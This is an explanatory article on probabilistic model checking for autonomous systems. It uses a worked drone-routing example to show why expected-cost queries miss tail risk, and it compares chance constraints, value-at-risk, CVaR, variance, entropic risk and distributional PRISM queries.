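# Verifying safety-critical autonomous systems against the full distribution of cost and performance

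## What does a model checker normally report about a system's costs?

Probabilistic model checking is an automated method for verifying systems whose behaviour is partly random. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model, which specifies the states the system can be in, the possible steps between them, and the probability of each step. The engineer also writes a requirement in a formal language, usually a temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "eventually" and "always"). A program called a model checker then works through the entire model and reports either whether the requirement holds or the value of the quantity it specifies. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, an introductory chapter, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker trace the randomness to sources such as failing components, lost packets on wireless links and the unpredictable timing of events. Their examples of such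 systems include airbag controllers and cardiac pacemakers.

The earliest probabilistic model checking algorithms date from the 1980s and were designed to verify that randomised programs work correctly. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey of some twenty-five years of applications, describes how researchers then began to analyse the performance and reliability of computer networks and later, after adding costs and rewards to the models, quantities such as power consumption. Industrial-strength tools appeared only in the 2000s, according to *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska and Parker). PRISM and Storm are two of the general-purpose model checkers in use today.

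Many requirements on such systems concern quality of service, meaning how well the system does its job rather than whether it does it at all. The usual measures are the time a task takes, the energy it uses, the delay before a message arrives, and throughput, the amount of work completed per unit of time. The 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues gives two typical examples. The probability that a server takes more than one second to respond should be at most 0.02, and a network should run for at least 200 hours on average before it fails. The server requirement limits how often responses may be slow, but the network requirement limits only an average, so individual failure times may vary widely around it.

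### Runs, rewards and policies

The simplest model is the Markov chain. It has a set of states, and from each state it moves to another (or stays put) with fixed probabilities that add up to 1. The next move depends only on the current state, so the state must include anything about the past that matters. In their introductory chapter, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. From its starting square, the robot stays put with probability 0.2, moves east with probability 0.35, south with 0.4 and south-east with 0.05.

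A run is one execution of the model, from its start until the event of interest, such as a robot's arrival at a goal. The probability of any finite stretch of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, if the robot stays put with probability 0.2 and goes south with probability 0.4 at each step, the probability that it stays put twice and then goes south is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.016.

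To include energy or time, the modeller attaches a number to each state or step and adds these numbers up along the run. Researchers call such a number a reward, even when it measures something undesirable. According to the PRISM manual, its own examples (expected time, lost messages, energy consumption) are all costs, but it keeps the word "reward" because the classical literature on decision models uses it. "Cost" is clearer whenever less is better. One model can have several reward structures, such as one for elapsed time and another for the number of failures.

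Since the run is random, so is its total reward. The reward distribution gives the probability of each possible total, which determines the mean, the variance and the share of runs that exceed a given limit. For costs, distributional verification means checking properties of this distribution. *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking* (Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng, 2024) extended PRISM with queries of that kind. Other work, including *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) and *Model checking Markov chains as distribution transformers* (Aghamov, 2024), considers the probabilities of being in each state after each step and checks whether that sequence meets a requirement. For example, the requirement might be that the probability of one particular state is repeatedly at least 0.249.

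A Markov chain includes no choices, so the standard model for a system whose controller has choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). Each state of an MDP offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A policy is the rule the controller uses to choose actions. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain, called the induced chain. Probabilities and averages in an MDP are defined only for a given policy, because without one there is no distribution over runs.

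*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a children's board game, Orchard. The players throw a die each round. Four of its faces show a fruit, which a player picks from the matching tree. One face shows a raven, and when it comes up, the raven moves a step closer to the orchard. The last shows a basket, which lets the player pick any remaining fruit. The players win if they empty the trees before the raven arrives. They make a choice only when the die shows the basket, yet the model of the full game has 22,469 states.

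The open choices in an MDP may belong to a controller trying to meet the requirement, but they can also represent a part of the environment for which the modeller has no probabilities, such as the order in which an operating system schedules its processes. PRISM therefore counts a requirement with a numerical bound as true of an MDP only if it holds under every policy.

### The two standard questions

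The first standard question is how likely a run is to ever reach a certain kind of state, such as a crash, a goal or a delivered message. In PRISM's notation, which Storm also accepts, this is `P=? [ F "goal" ]`, where F stands for "eventually". The second question is how much reward a run accumulates on average before it reaches that state, written `R=? [ F "goal" ]`. This average is called the expected reward, and it is the mean of the reward distribution. For an MDP, the user asks for the smallest or largest value over all policies, using operators such as `Pmax` and `Rmin`. Replacing `=?` with a bound turns either query into a requirement. For example, `R{"time"}<=10 [ F "terminate" ]` requires a mean running time of at most 10.

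For the Orchard game, Volk and colleagues report that the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. The mean length of a game is between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, depending on how the players use the basket. These are the lowest and highest means that any policy can achieve, and they do not show how much individual games vary in length.

Kwiatkowska and Parker define expected reward so that any run that never reaches the target has an infinite total, and PRISM follows the same convention. If such runs have a positive probability, however small, the expected reward is infinite. A finite expected reward therefore means that the system reaches its target with probability 1.

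*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of tools by a large group of their developers, lists these two questions among the field's three "basic problems". The third is the long-run probability of being in a given state, and the paper describes tool support for such problems as broad and mature. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and states that most methods allow reasoning only about the expected value of a property. That is accurate for the R operator but a little too strong for the tools. PRISM's P operator accepts a limit on the number of steps, so it can already return the probability that a run finishes within, say, 100 steps, which is one point on the distribution of running time. Storm accepts a limit on any accumulated reward, and Volk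 and colleagues use this to plot the chance of winning Orchard within 0 to 40 rounds. They present such queries after the classical ones, in a subsection headed "Beyond".

So model checkers can report some information beyond the mean, but the user has to ask for it and know which limit to ask about. A plain query about energy or time returns only the mean, which is not enough to evaluate a chance constraint (a limit together with the probability of keeping to it), a value-at-risk or a conditional value-at-risk.

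### Why the mean is cheap to compute

The method is easiest to see on a probability. Kwiatkowska and Parker work through a chain with six states, s0 to s5, and ask from each state how probable it is to reach a state with the label b without passing through one with the label a. For four of the states a simple graph search settles the matter: the probability is 0 from s1 and s3, and 1 from s4 and s5. That leaves one equation for each of the other two. From s2 the chain stays put with probability 0.1, moves to s3 with 0.1, to s5 with 0.3 and to s4 with 0.5, so

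x2 = 0.1·x2 + 0.1·0 + 0.3·1 + 0.5·1,

which gives x2 = 8/9. From s0 the chain moves to s1 with probability 0.1 and to s2 with 0.9, so x0 = 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8.

Expected cost works in the same way. Let x(s) be the mean cost still to come when the system is in state s, let r(s) be the cost of one step from s, and let P(s, s′) be the probability that this step leads to s′. In the target state nothing more is due, so x is 0 there. In every other state the system pays r(s) and then faces the mean cost of wherever it lands:

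x(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over all next states s′.

This gives one linear equation per state, with as many unknowns as equations. The equations are correct because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the parts depend on one another. The equation for s therefore uses only one number from each successor s′, its mean remaining cost. It does not depend on how the remaining cost from s′ is spread around that mean, or on the cost accumulated before reaching s.

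The probability of exceeding a limit does not have this property. Whether a run that reaches s′ will stay within 20 units depends on how many units it has already used, so one number per state is not enough.

The time needed to solve the linear equations grows polynomially with the number of states. For large models, the tools usually improve an initial guess step by step rather than solve the equations exactly, so the answer depends on a precision setting. When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision from one millionth to 0.1, the reported chance of winning Orchard dropped from 0.6314 to 0.5815.

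An MDP needs only a small change. In each state the equation takes the minimum (or maximum) over the available actions:

x(s) = min over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation, the basis of dynamic programming. Each state still has one equation, and taking the action that attains the minimum in each state is an optimal policy.

### A drone with two routes

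Drones are a common test case in this literature. The benchmarks of Elsayed-Aly and colleagues include a drone that must manage its battery, and Ji and colleagues model a flight as a Markov chain with five phases from take-off to landing, where each transition uses energy. For that flight, PRISM's expected-reward query returns a mean total energy use of 7.51. The standard deviation, which Ji and colleagues had to derive separately, is 4.91, so totals far from 7.51 are not rare.

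A smaller, invented example can be worked through by hand. A drone must fly to a docking station, and its controller chooses between two routes. Route A costs 10 units of energy with probability 0.9 and 16 units with probability 0.1, perhaps because of occasional headwind. Route B always costs 12 units. At the station, the drone tries to dock until it succeeds. Each attempt costs 2 units and succeeds with probability 0.8. The battery holds 20 units.

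This is an MDP with a single decision, at the start. The cost is energy, and a run ends when the drone has docked. Let x be the mean energy for docking. The drone pays 2 units for an attempt, and with probability 0.2 it is back where it was:

x = 2 + 0.2x, so 0.8x = 2 and x = 2.5.

The flight uses 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 16 = 10.6 units of energy on average on route A, and 12 on route B. Because means add, the same 2.5 can be added to the average for either route, no matter how much energy the drone has left on arrival.

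| Route | Mean energy for the flight | Mean energy for docking | Mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.6 | 2.5 | 13.1 |
| B | 12 | 2.5 | 14.5 |

Suppose the specification requires mean energy use of at most 15 units. Both routes satisfy this requirement, and so does a controller that chooses between them by tossing a coin, because its mean lies between theirs. A model checker would therefore confirm the requirement for every policy. To find the policy with the lowest expected energy, we can use the query `R{"energy"}min=? [ F "docked" ]`, for which the model checker would return 13.1 and choose route A.

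No run uses 13.1 or 14.5 units, because all the costs in the example are even numbers and so every total is even. The equations also don't include the battery's capacity, so the means and the choice of route would be the same with a battery of 14 units or 200. The value of 2.5 for docking even averages over long series of failed attempts that a real drone could not complete because its battery would run out.

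## What does a limit on the average guarantee about a single run?

A limit on the mean restricts individual runs only weakly. Both of the drone's routes meet the specification, a mean of at most 15 units. Since all totals are even, a run that exceeds the battery's 20 units needs at least 22. The specification is useful for safety only if a mean of at most 15 allows few such runs.

### What follows from the mean alone

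Markov's inequality, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, applies to any cost that is never negative. If X is the total cost of a run, E[X] is its mean and a is a positive limit, then

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a.

To prove the inequality, we replace every cost of at least a with a, and every smaller cost with 0. This never raises the cost of a run, so the new mean is at most E[X]. The new mean equals a · P(X ≥ a), so dividing by a gives P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

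For the drone, a mean cost of at most 15 units allows up to 15/22, or about 68%, of runs to have a cost of 22 units or more. The mean alone can't give a tighter bound, because if 15 out of every 22 runs have a cost of 22 units and the rest have a cost of zero, the mean is exactly 15.

Every run uses at least 12 units of energy, 10 for the flight and 2 for one successful docking attempt, so we can apply Markov's inequality to the energy used beyond those 12 units. This excess has a mean of at most 3, and it is 10 in a run that uses 22 units, so the bound falls to 30%. To guarantee in this way that at most 1% of runs exceed the battery's capacity, an engineer would have to require a mean total energy use of at most 12.1 units. Neither route meets that requirement, although fewer than 1% of runs on both exceed the battery's capacity.

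### What the variance adds

The variance σ² is the mean squared distance from the mean, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. If we know the variance as well as the mean μ, we can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any a > 0:

P(X ≥ μ + a) ≤ σ² / (σ² + a²).

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a short proof. Measure the distance from the mean in standard deviations, so that Z = (X − μ)/σ has mean 0 and variance 1, and let v = a/σ. Then Z ≥ v holds exactly when 1 + vZ ≥ 1 + v². In that case the fraction (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²) is at least 1, and so is its square. In every other case the square is still at least 0. The probability that Z ≥ v is therefore at most the mean of the square. Since the mean of (1 + vZ)² is 1 + 2v·0 + v²·1 = 1 + v², this gives

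P(Z ≥ v) ≤ (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)² = 1/(1 + v²),

which is the same as σ²/(σ² + a²).

On route B, the only random quantity is the number of docking attempts. Its variance is 0.2/0.8² = 0.3125, and each attempt uses 2 units of energy, so the variance of the energy is 4 × 0.3125 = 1.25. The mean is 14.5, which is 7.5 below 22, so Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of using at least 22 units by 1.25/(1.25 + 56.25), or about 0.022. Markov's inequality gives only 0.66. The true probability is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, because the first four docking attempts must all fail. Knowing the variance improves the bound by a factor of thirty, but the bound is still almost fourteen times the true probability. For route A, where the headwind raises the variance to 4.49, the bound is 0.054 and the true probability is 0.0043.

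Ion and colleagues show that the inequality is sharp, so a better proof would not close this gap. They also show that for each v exactly one distribution attains the bound, and that it has only two possible values. For route B's mean and variance, that distribution gives a cost of 22 with probability 1/46 and 14⅓ otherwise. An engineer who knows only the mean and variance cannot tell whether the system's costs follow this distribution or route B's.

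If the distribution has a single peak, the bound for limits far enough above the mean falls to four-ninths of Cantelli's value. However, Ion and colleagues' definition of a single peak allows at most one individual value to have positive probability. The drone's total can be 14, 16, 18 and so on, each with positive probability, so this tighter bound does not apply.

Cantelli's inequality is much more useful when the limit is many standard deviations above the mean. Wang, Hoffmann and Reps (2020), in *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs*, built a tool that automatically bounds the variance of a program's cost. In their running example, a point starts at 0 and moves at each step by a random distance between −1 and 2 until it reaches position d. The cost is the number of steps, and its mean is at most 2d + 4. For d = 100, Markov's inequality gives a bound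 of 0.51 on the probability that the walk takes at least 4d steps, about twice the mean. Applying Markov's inequality to the square of the cost gives 0.26, and Cantelli's inequality, with a variance of at most 22d + 28, gives 0.055. As d grows, the first two bounds approach 1/2 and 1/4, but Cantelli's approaches 0, because the gap between the mean and the limit grows in proportion to d while the standard deviation grows at most in proportion to √d.

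### Distributions that a mean describes badly

The mean is most misleading when few runs come close to it, as can happen when a distribution has several peaks. In the five-phase flight model of Ji and colleagues, energy use has a mean of 7.51, a standard deviation of 4.91 and a distribution with two peaks. The mean lies to the right of the lower peak and far from the upper one, and few flights use about 7.51 units. In this model, going from stable flight into manoeuvring takes more energy, while landing after a descent takes very little, so flights with a lot of manoeuvring probably make up the upper peak. An engineer who treats 7.51 units as typical when sizing a battery would be planning for a flight that rarely happens.

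Adding the standard deviation does not help much here. One standard deviation above the mean is 12.42 units, and Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at least half of all flights stay within that amount. Ji and colleagues also consider the requirement that a flight use at most 15 units with probability at least 0.65. A version of the inequality that uses the third moment (the mean of the cubed cost) guarantees a probability of at least 0.68, so the requirement is met. If the required probability is 0.8, the system still meets the requirement, but the inequality cannot prove it.

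A long tail can also make very high-cost runs more likely without changing the mean. In the strict sense, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a limit shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the limit grows. A Markov chain with finitely many states and fixed step costs cannot produce such a tail if it is certain to reach its target, because the probability that it has not yet arrived falls by at least a constant factor over every sufficiently long stretch of steps. But that factor can be close to 1, and then very high-cost runs are not so rare. If each docking attempt used 0.25 units of energy instead of 2 and succeeded with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8, the mean energy for docking would still be 2.5 and route B's mean total would still be 14.5. But the drone would need more than 20 units whenever the first 32 attempts failed, which has probability 0.034, about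 twenty times the original figure.

Rare, high-cost runs also make the mean itself hard to establish by simulation. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) simulated a benchmark that counts the draws needed to complete a set of coupons. The average over 1,000 runs was 12.90, but at the chosen confidence level their method gave only a lower limit of 11.82 on the true mean, and no upper limit. When costs have no known maximum, an event too rare to appear in the sample can raise the mean by any amount if its cost is high enough.

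A system can also meet a limit on the average and still have rare runs that go badly wrong. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) gives a mild example, in which an employee is choosing how to get to work. The car has the lowest mean time, 33 minutes, but it takes 71 minutes with probability 1/10 and averages just under 29 otherwise. If the employee wants to arrive within 40 minutes with probability 95%, the car is not good enough. Checking for low variance instead would not be enough, because the bicycle always takes 45 minutes, so it has no variance but misses the 40-minute limit every time.

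A rarer, higher-cost branch can barely change the mean. Suppose that a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000 and adds 1,000 units of cost. Route B's mean rises from 14.5 to 14.6, which is still within the specification. Its variance rises from 1.25 to about 101, so an engineer who checks the variance would notice the problem. But Cantelli's bound on the probability of a cost of 22 or more then rises to 0.65, hardly better than Markov's, while the true probability is about 0.0017. A fault that keeps the run from ever reaching its target does show up in the mean, because it makes the expected cost infinite.

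### When the mean is the right measure

The most practical reason the mean became the standard answer is that it is easy to compute. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) studies the harder problem of deciding whether the total cost stays within a budget with at least a given probability, and shows that it is PP-complete even for Markov chains without cycles. PP is the class of problems that ask whether a randomised computation outputs yes in more than half of its random outcomes, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them. With cycles, the budget problem can be solved using polynomial memory, but it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a number given by a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications is positive.

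These results describe the worst case, where a budget can be an enormous number that takes only a few digits to write down. For MDPs, *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the numerical size of the budget, which is manageable for a battery of 20 units. On larger models, computing more than the mean can take much longer. In one benchmark by Elsayed-Aly and colleagues, a robot crosses a 150-by-150 grid with obstacles that delay it. PRISM found the policy with the lowest mean time in under a second. Computing the full distribution for that policy took 1,838 seconds, and searching for the policy with the lowest average over its worst outcomes took 15,051 seconds, more than four hours. In three of their five case studies, however, computing the full distribution for a fixed policy also took less than a second.

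The mean is also the right quantity for anyone who cares about the total over many independent missions. The mean of the total over n missions is n times the mean of one mission, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √n, so the total becomes more predictable relative to its size. The table shows this for 10,000 independent missions, and the number in which the drone needs more energy than the battery holds.

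| Route | Mean total energy | Standard deviation of the total | Mean number of missions that run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 131,000 | 212 | 43 |
| B | 145,000 | 112 | 16 |

An operator who has to buy the energy can plan on 131,000 units for route A and will almost certainly be right to within 1%. Route A saves 14,000 units over route B, and knowing the distribution's shape is unlikely to change a decision based on total energy. (The totals include a very small amount of energy that drones with empty batteries could not actually have drawn.) However, drones on route A also lose power on 27 more missions, which the energy totals don't show.

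This relies on the flights being independent. If all 10,000 drones fly route A on the same day and meet the same wind, the mean total is still 131,000 units, but the actual total is almost never close to that. On a calm day the fleet uses about 125,000 units and about 3 drones run out. On a windy day, which has probability 0.1, it uses about 185,000 units and about 400 drones run out.

Even for a single mission, the mean is the correct criterion if harm is proportional to cost. If every unit of energy has the same price, the expected bill is that price times the mean energy, and the spread doesn't matter to someone who only wants the lowest expected bill. With the battery, harm is not proportional to energy use, because a run that uses 20 units is harmless but a run that needs 22 leaves the drone without power.

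The average can account for this harm if the model adds a penalty, measured in units of energy, for each empty battery. In the example, route A saves 14,000 units but leads to about 27 additional empty batteries, a saving of roughly 520 units for each one. Route A is therefore better on average if the penalty is below about 520 units, and otherwise route B is. This is a sound way to decide, but it has two drawbacks. First, to apply the penalty, the model has to track how much energy the drone has already used, so the state space grows and the mean loses much of its computational advantage. Second, someone has to set the penalty, which is easy enough if the drone comes down in an empty field but much harder if it may fall on a person.

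## How is a requirement on the whole distribution written?

To write a requirement about the drone's battery, an engineer has to replace the mean with a number that depends on the highest-cost runs, and then bound that number. A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of costs into a single number. The mean and the worst possible cost are both risk measures, and most of the measures below lie between them. They differ mainly in which features of the distribution they leave out.

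### Chance constraints and value-at-risk

A chance constraint consists of a limit c and a probability α:

P(X ≤ c) ≥ α.

In other words, the exceedance probability P(X > c) must be at most 1 − α. The drone's battery holds 20 units, so c = 20, and a run on route B exceeds this with probability 0.0016. A run on route A exceeds it if the first five docking attempts fail in calm air or the first two fail in a headwind, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.0043.

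Route B therefore meets the requirement "at most 20 units with probability at least 0.998", while route A, which has the lower mean, does not. Both routes would pass if the required probability were 0.99, so the result depends on the chosen probability as well as the limit.

Value-at-risk fixes the probability and asks for the limit:

VaR_α(X) = min { c : P(X ≤ c) ≥ α }.

At level 0.99, route A has a VaR of 20, because it stays within 18 units with probability 0.979 and within 20 with probability 0.996. Route B has a VaR of 18, because it stays within 16 units with probability 0.96 and within 18 with probability 0.992. Notation varies between papers. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a survey of risk in optimal control, uses α for the share of runs beyond the limit, so its level 0.01 is level 0.99 here.

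Neither a chance constraint nor VaR depends on how far the worst runs exceed the limit. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give an extreme example. One controller costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At level 0.7 the VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second, which costs ten billion in a fifth of its runs.

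The drone's specification has the same weakness. With the rare fault that adds 1,000 units of cost on one flight in 10,000, route B still has a VaR of 18 at level 0.99 and satisfies the 0.998 requirement. Whether this matters depends on the harm. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for costs where the amount matters. An empty battery is close to a yes-or-no event, since the drone comes down whether it needs 22 units or 40. With a repair bill or a delay, the amount matters.

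VaR can also jump after a tiny change in the probabilities. Budde and colleagues use a quantity that is 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each. Its VaR at level 0.5 is 1, but moving any probability from 1 to 2 raises the VaR to 2. The same thing happens on route B at level 0.992, the exact probability of staying within 18 units. If docking succeeds with probability 0.799 instead of 0.8, the VaR at that level rises from 18 to 20, while the probability of needing more than 20 units rises only from 0.00160 to 0.00163. The exceedance probability is therefore more informative than the VaR when a system is close to the boundary.

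### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Formally, it averages VaR over all levels above α:

CVaR_α(X) = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from α to 1.

On route B, 0.8% of runs use more than 18 units, averaging 20.5. To make up the worst 1% for the CVaR at level 0.99, we add 0.2% from the runs that use exactly 18. The CVaR is then (0.8 × 20.5 + 0.2 × 18)/1 = 20. On route A, 0.43% of runs use more than 20 units, averaging 22.5, and the other 0.57% come from runs that use exactly 20, so the CVaR is 21.07.

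This calculation is easy to get wrong when costs are discrete. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues give the correct integral but describe the result as the expected loss when the loss is at least the VaR. That description is accurate only if the probability of a cost exactly equal to the VaR is zero, a condition that Wang and Chapman state. On route B, runs of 18 units or more make up 4% of the total and average 18.5 units, well below the CVaR of 20.

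CVaR also has an equivalent form as a minimum over a budget b:

CVaR_α(X) = min over b of ( b + E[max(X − b, 0)] / (1 − α) ).

We can think of b as an energy budget. Each unit of the budget adds 1 to the total, and each expected unit of use beyond it adds 1/(1 − α), which is 100 at level 0.99. On route B, a budget of 16 gives 16 + 100 × 0.1 = 26, a budget of 18 gives 18 + 100 × 0.02 = 20, and a budget of 20 gives 20 + 100 × 0.004 = 20.4. The best of these budgets is 18, and the VaR is always an optimal budget. For any fixed b, the expression in brackets is an ordinary mean, and algorithms that search for a policy with low CVaR use this fact.

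CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level α, so a CVaR of at most c implies that a run exceeds c with probability at most 1 − α. The reverse is false. Route A stays within 20 units with probability at least 0.99, but its CVaR at that level is 21.07. Route B has a CVaR of exactly 20, so it satisfies both requirements.

A limit on CVaR also restricts how often very large costs can occur. If the worst 1% of runs have a mean cost of at most 20 and costs are never negative, then by Markov's inequality at most 2% of those runs can cost 1,000 or more, which is one run in 5,000 overall. No limit on VaR at level 0.99 gives such a guarantee. The rare 1,000-unit fault, which left route B's VaR at 18, raises its CVaR from 20 to 30. CVaR also doesn't jump as VaR does. When the docking probability drops to 0.799, the CVaR at level 0.992 rises only from 20.50 to 20.51.

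But CVaR is still a mean, so different tails can have the same CVaR, just as different distributions can have the same mean. If every run in the worst 1% has a cost of 20, the CVaR is 20. It is also 20 if 99 out of every 100 of those runs have a cost of 18 and the other has a cost of 218. CVaR also doesn't measure costs below the VaR, so an engineer who cares about the energy bill still needs a requirement on the mean.

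### Variance and entropic risk

The variance, E[(X − E[X])²], uses the whole distribution, but it counts a cost far below the mean as heavily as a cost equally far above it. Wang and Chapman point out that this makes it a poor measure for flood control, where only high water does damage. Engineers often minimise the sum of the mean and a multiple of the variance. Majumdar and Pavone show how this can favour the worse of two controllers. Under four equally likely disturbances, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first costs less under one disturbance and the same under the rest. Yet its mean plus variance is 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, against 2.75 + 0.69 = 3.44 for the other. Its cost of 1 raises the variance by more than it lowers the mean, so a robot that minimises the sum chooses the second controller.

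One way to avoid this is to count only deviations above the mean, for example with E[X] + λ · E[max(X − E[X], 0)], where λ is between 0 and 1. A controller never scores worse on this measure for reducing its cost, but the measure isn't tied to any particular limit.

Entropic risk, which control theorists have used for decades, gives high costs exponentially more weight:

(1/γ) · log E[exp(γX)], with γ > 0.

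For small γ, entropic risk is approximately the mean plus γ/2 times the variance, and it approaches the mean as γ approaches 0. Larger values of γ put more weight on the upper tail. According to Wang and Chapman, a controller can minimise entropic risk without remembering the cost so far, as it can with the mean.

The difficulty is choosing γ. The drone's docking energy is independent of the route and adds the same amount to the risk of both, so only the flight affects the comparison. Route A has the lower entropic risk when γ is below about 0.47, and route B does above that. From about 0.80 upwards, the measure is infinite for both, because the exponential weight grows faster with the number of failed docking attempts than the probability of that many failures shrinks. None of these thresholds depends on the battery's capacity, so an engineer who has to keep the drone's energy use within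 20 units has no obvious reason to choose 0.3 rather than 0.6, even though the two values select different routes.

The value of γ also depends on the unit of measurement. Recording the same energy in units half as large doubles every cost. An engineer who keeps γ = 0.3 after this change gets the ranking that γ = 0.6 gave before, and switches from route A to route B.

### Comparing distributions at every limit

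Stochastic dominance compares two distributions without choosing a level or a parameter. A cost X is stochastically no larger than Y if

P(X > c) ≤ P(Y > c) for every limit c.

If this holds, the mean, VaR, CVaR and entropic risk of X are also no larger than those of Y, for any level and any γ. Budde and colleagues use this property to turn upper and lower limits on a distribution into limits on each of these measures. Mean plus variance lacks this property, as the two controllers with four disturbances show.

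A natural use is to compare a new version of a controller with the one it replaces, and to require that the new version be no more likely to exceed any limit at all. Often, however, neither distribution dominates. This is the case for the drone's two routes:

| Energy limit | Probability of exceeding it on route A | Probability of exceeding it on route B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.136 | 0.2 |
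| 16 | 0.107 | 0.04 |
| 18 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.0043 | 0.0016 |
| 22 | 0.00086 | 0.00032 |

Route A is better for limits up to 14 units. For every limit of 16 units or more, it is 2.68 times as likely as route B to exceed the limit. Neither route dominates the other, so someone has to decide which limits matter.

### Distributional queries

A model checker needs such a requirement in a formal language. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues extend PRISM's R operator for this purpose. For a Markov chain, a distributional query has the form

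`R^{f(r)}=? [ ψ ]`

where r is the reward structure to add up, such as energy, and ψ describes the task at whose completion the adding stops. The symbol f is the property of the resulting distribution that the user wants to know, such as the mean, variance, mode, VaR or CVaR. The query returns a value, which the user then compares with the limit in the specification.

The task ψ is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events along a run. Its operators include F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"), which it combines with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). An LTL formula generally describes an infinite run. For example, G ¬crash means that the drone never crashes. No finite part of a run can confirm this, because a crash might still come later, so there is no point at which to stop adding up the cost.

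Elsayed-Aly and colleagues therefore allow only co-safe formulas. A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, which is a finite beginning after which the formula is true however the run continues. F docked is co-safe, since once the drone has docked, the formula stays true whatever happens next. So is ¬crash U docked, which requires the drone to dock without crashing first. The cost of a run is the total accumulated by the end of its shortest good prefix. To find that point, the model checker translates the formula into a small automaton that tracks progress on the task, and runs it alongside the model.

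One of the paper's examples is

`R^{Var(energy)}=? [ F (goal1 ∧ F goal2) ]`.

In plain English, this means "What is the variance of the energy the robot uses until it has visited goal 1 and then goal 2?" The nested F makes the order matter, so a robot that passes goal 2 on its way to goal 1 has to go back to goal 2 to complete the task.

For an MDP, the query also has to specify what to optimise:

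`R^{CVaR0.9(time)}min=? [ F goal ]`.

This query is for the smallest mean time to reach the goal in the worst tenth of runs, over all policies. Only the mean and CVaR can be optimised, but once the model checker has found a policy, the user can query any other property of the induced chain, and for a different task if necessary.

For the drone, the query `R^{CVaR0.99(energy)}min=? [ F docked ]` returns 20, and the optimal policy takes route B. The ordinary expected-energy query returned 13.1, and its optimal policy took route A.

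A run that never completes its task has infinite cost, as in PRISM's original definition. Even a 0.0001 chance of never docking would make the drone's mean cost infinite, along with its CVaR at every level, but its VaR at level 0.99 would still be 18 on route B. For systems that can fail outright, a chance constraint or VaR can therefore remain informative when the mean and CVaR are both infinite. Alternatively, the modeller can give failure a large finite cost and keep using CVaR.

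### What model checkers could already do

Queries with a limit on accumulated reward, such as those that Storm accepts, are older than distributional queries. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, build on earlier logics that already allowed them. In such a logic, one can write the drone's requirement as

P≥0.998 ( true U≤20 docked ),

which means that the drone docks after using at most 20 units with probability at least 0.998. This is a chance constraint in all but name.

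Ummels and Baier added the quantile query, in which a question mark replaces the limit. The idea came from colleagues who worked on operating systems. They wanted to start from a probability, such as 0.9, and find the smallest bound on a process's waiting time that would hold with that probability, whatever the scheduler did, rather than check the probability of a given waiting time. For the drone, the query at level 0.99 returns 20 if the answer has to hold for every policy, and 18 if it only has to hold for at least one policy.

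Ummels and Baier proved that quantile queries take polynomial time if the required probability is 0 or 1. For other probabilities, their algorithm takes exponential time on MDPs. On Markov chains with integer rewards, its running time is polynomial in the size of the largest reward. Later researchers built practical tools for quantiles, some of which handle several objectives at once. The newer distributional queries add measures such as variance and CVaR, all obtained from a single computation of the whole distribution.

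A chance constraint can also be written as a requirement on a mean. Let I be 1 if a run uses more than 20 units of energy and 0 otherwise. The mean of I is the exceedance probability. For this reason, Wang and Chapman classify methods that limit the probability of a harmful event as risk-neutral, together with methods that minimise the expected cost. An engineer could compute this mean with PRISM's ordinary expected-reward query by adding a counter for the energy used to the drone's state and giving a reward of 1 for docking after more than 20 units. The query would return 0.0043 on route A. This mean is harder to compute than the mean energy because the counter enlarges the state space.

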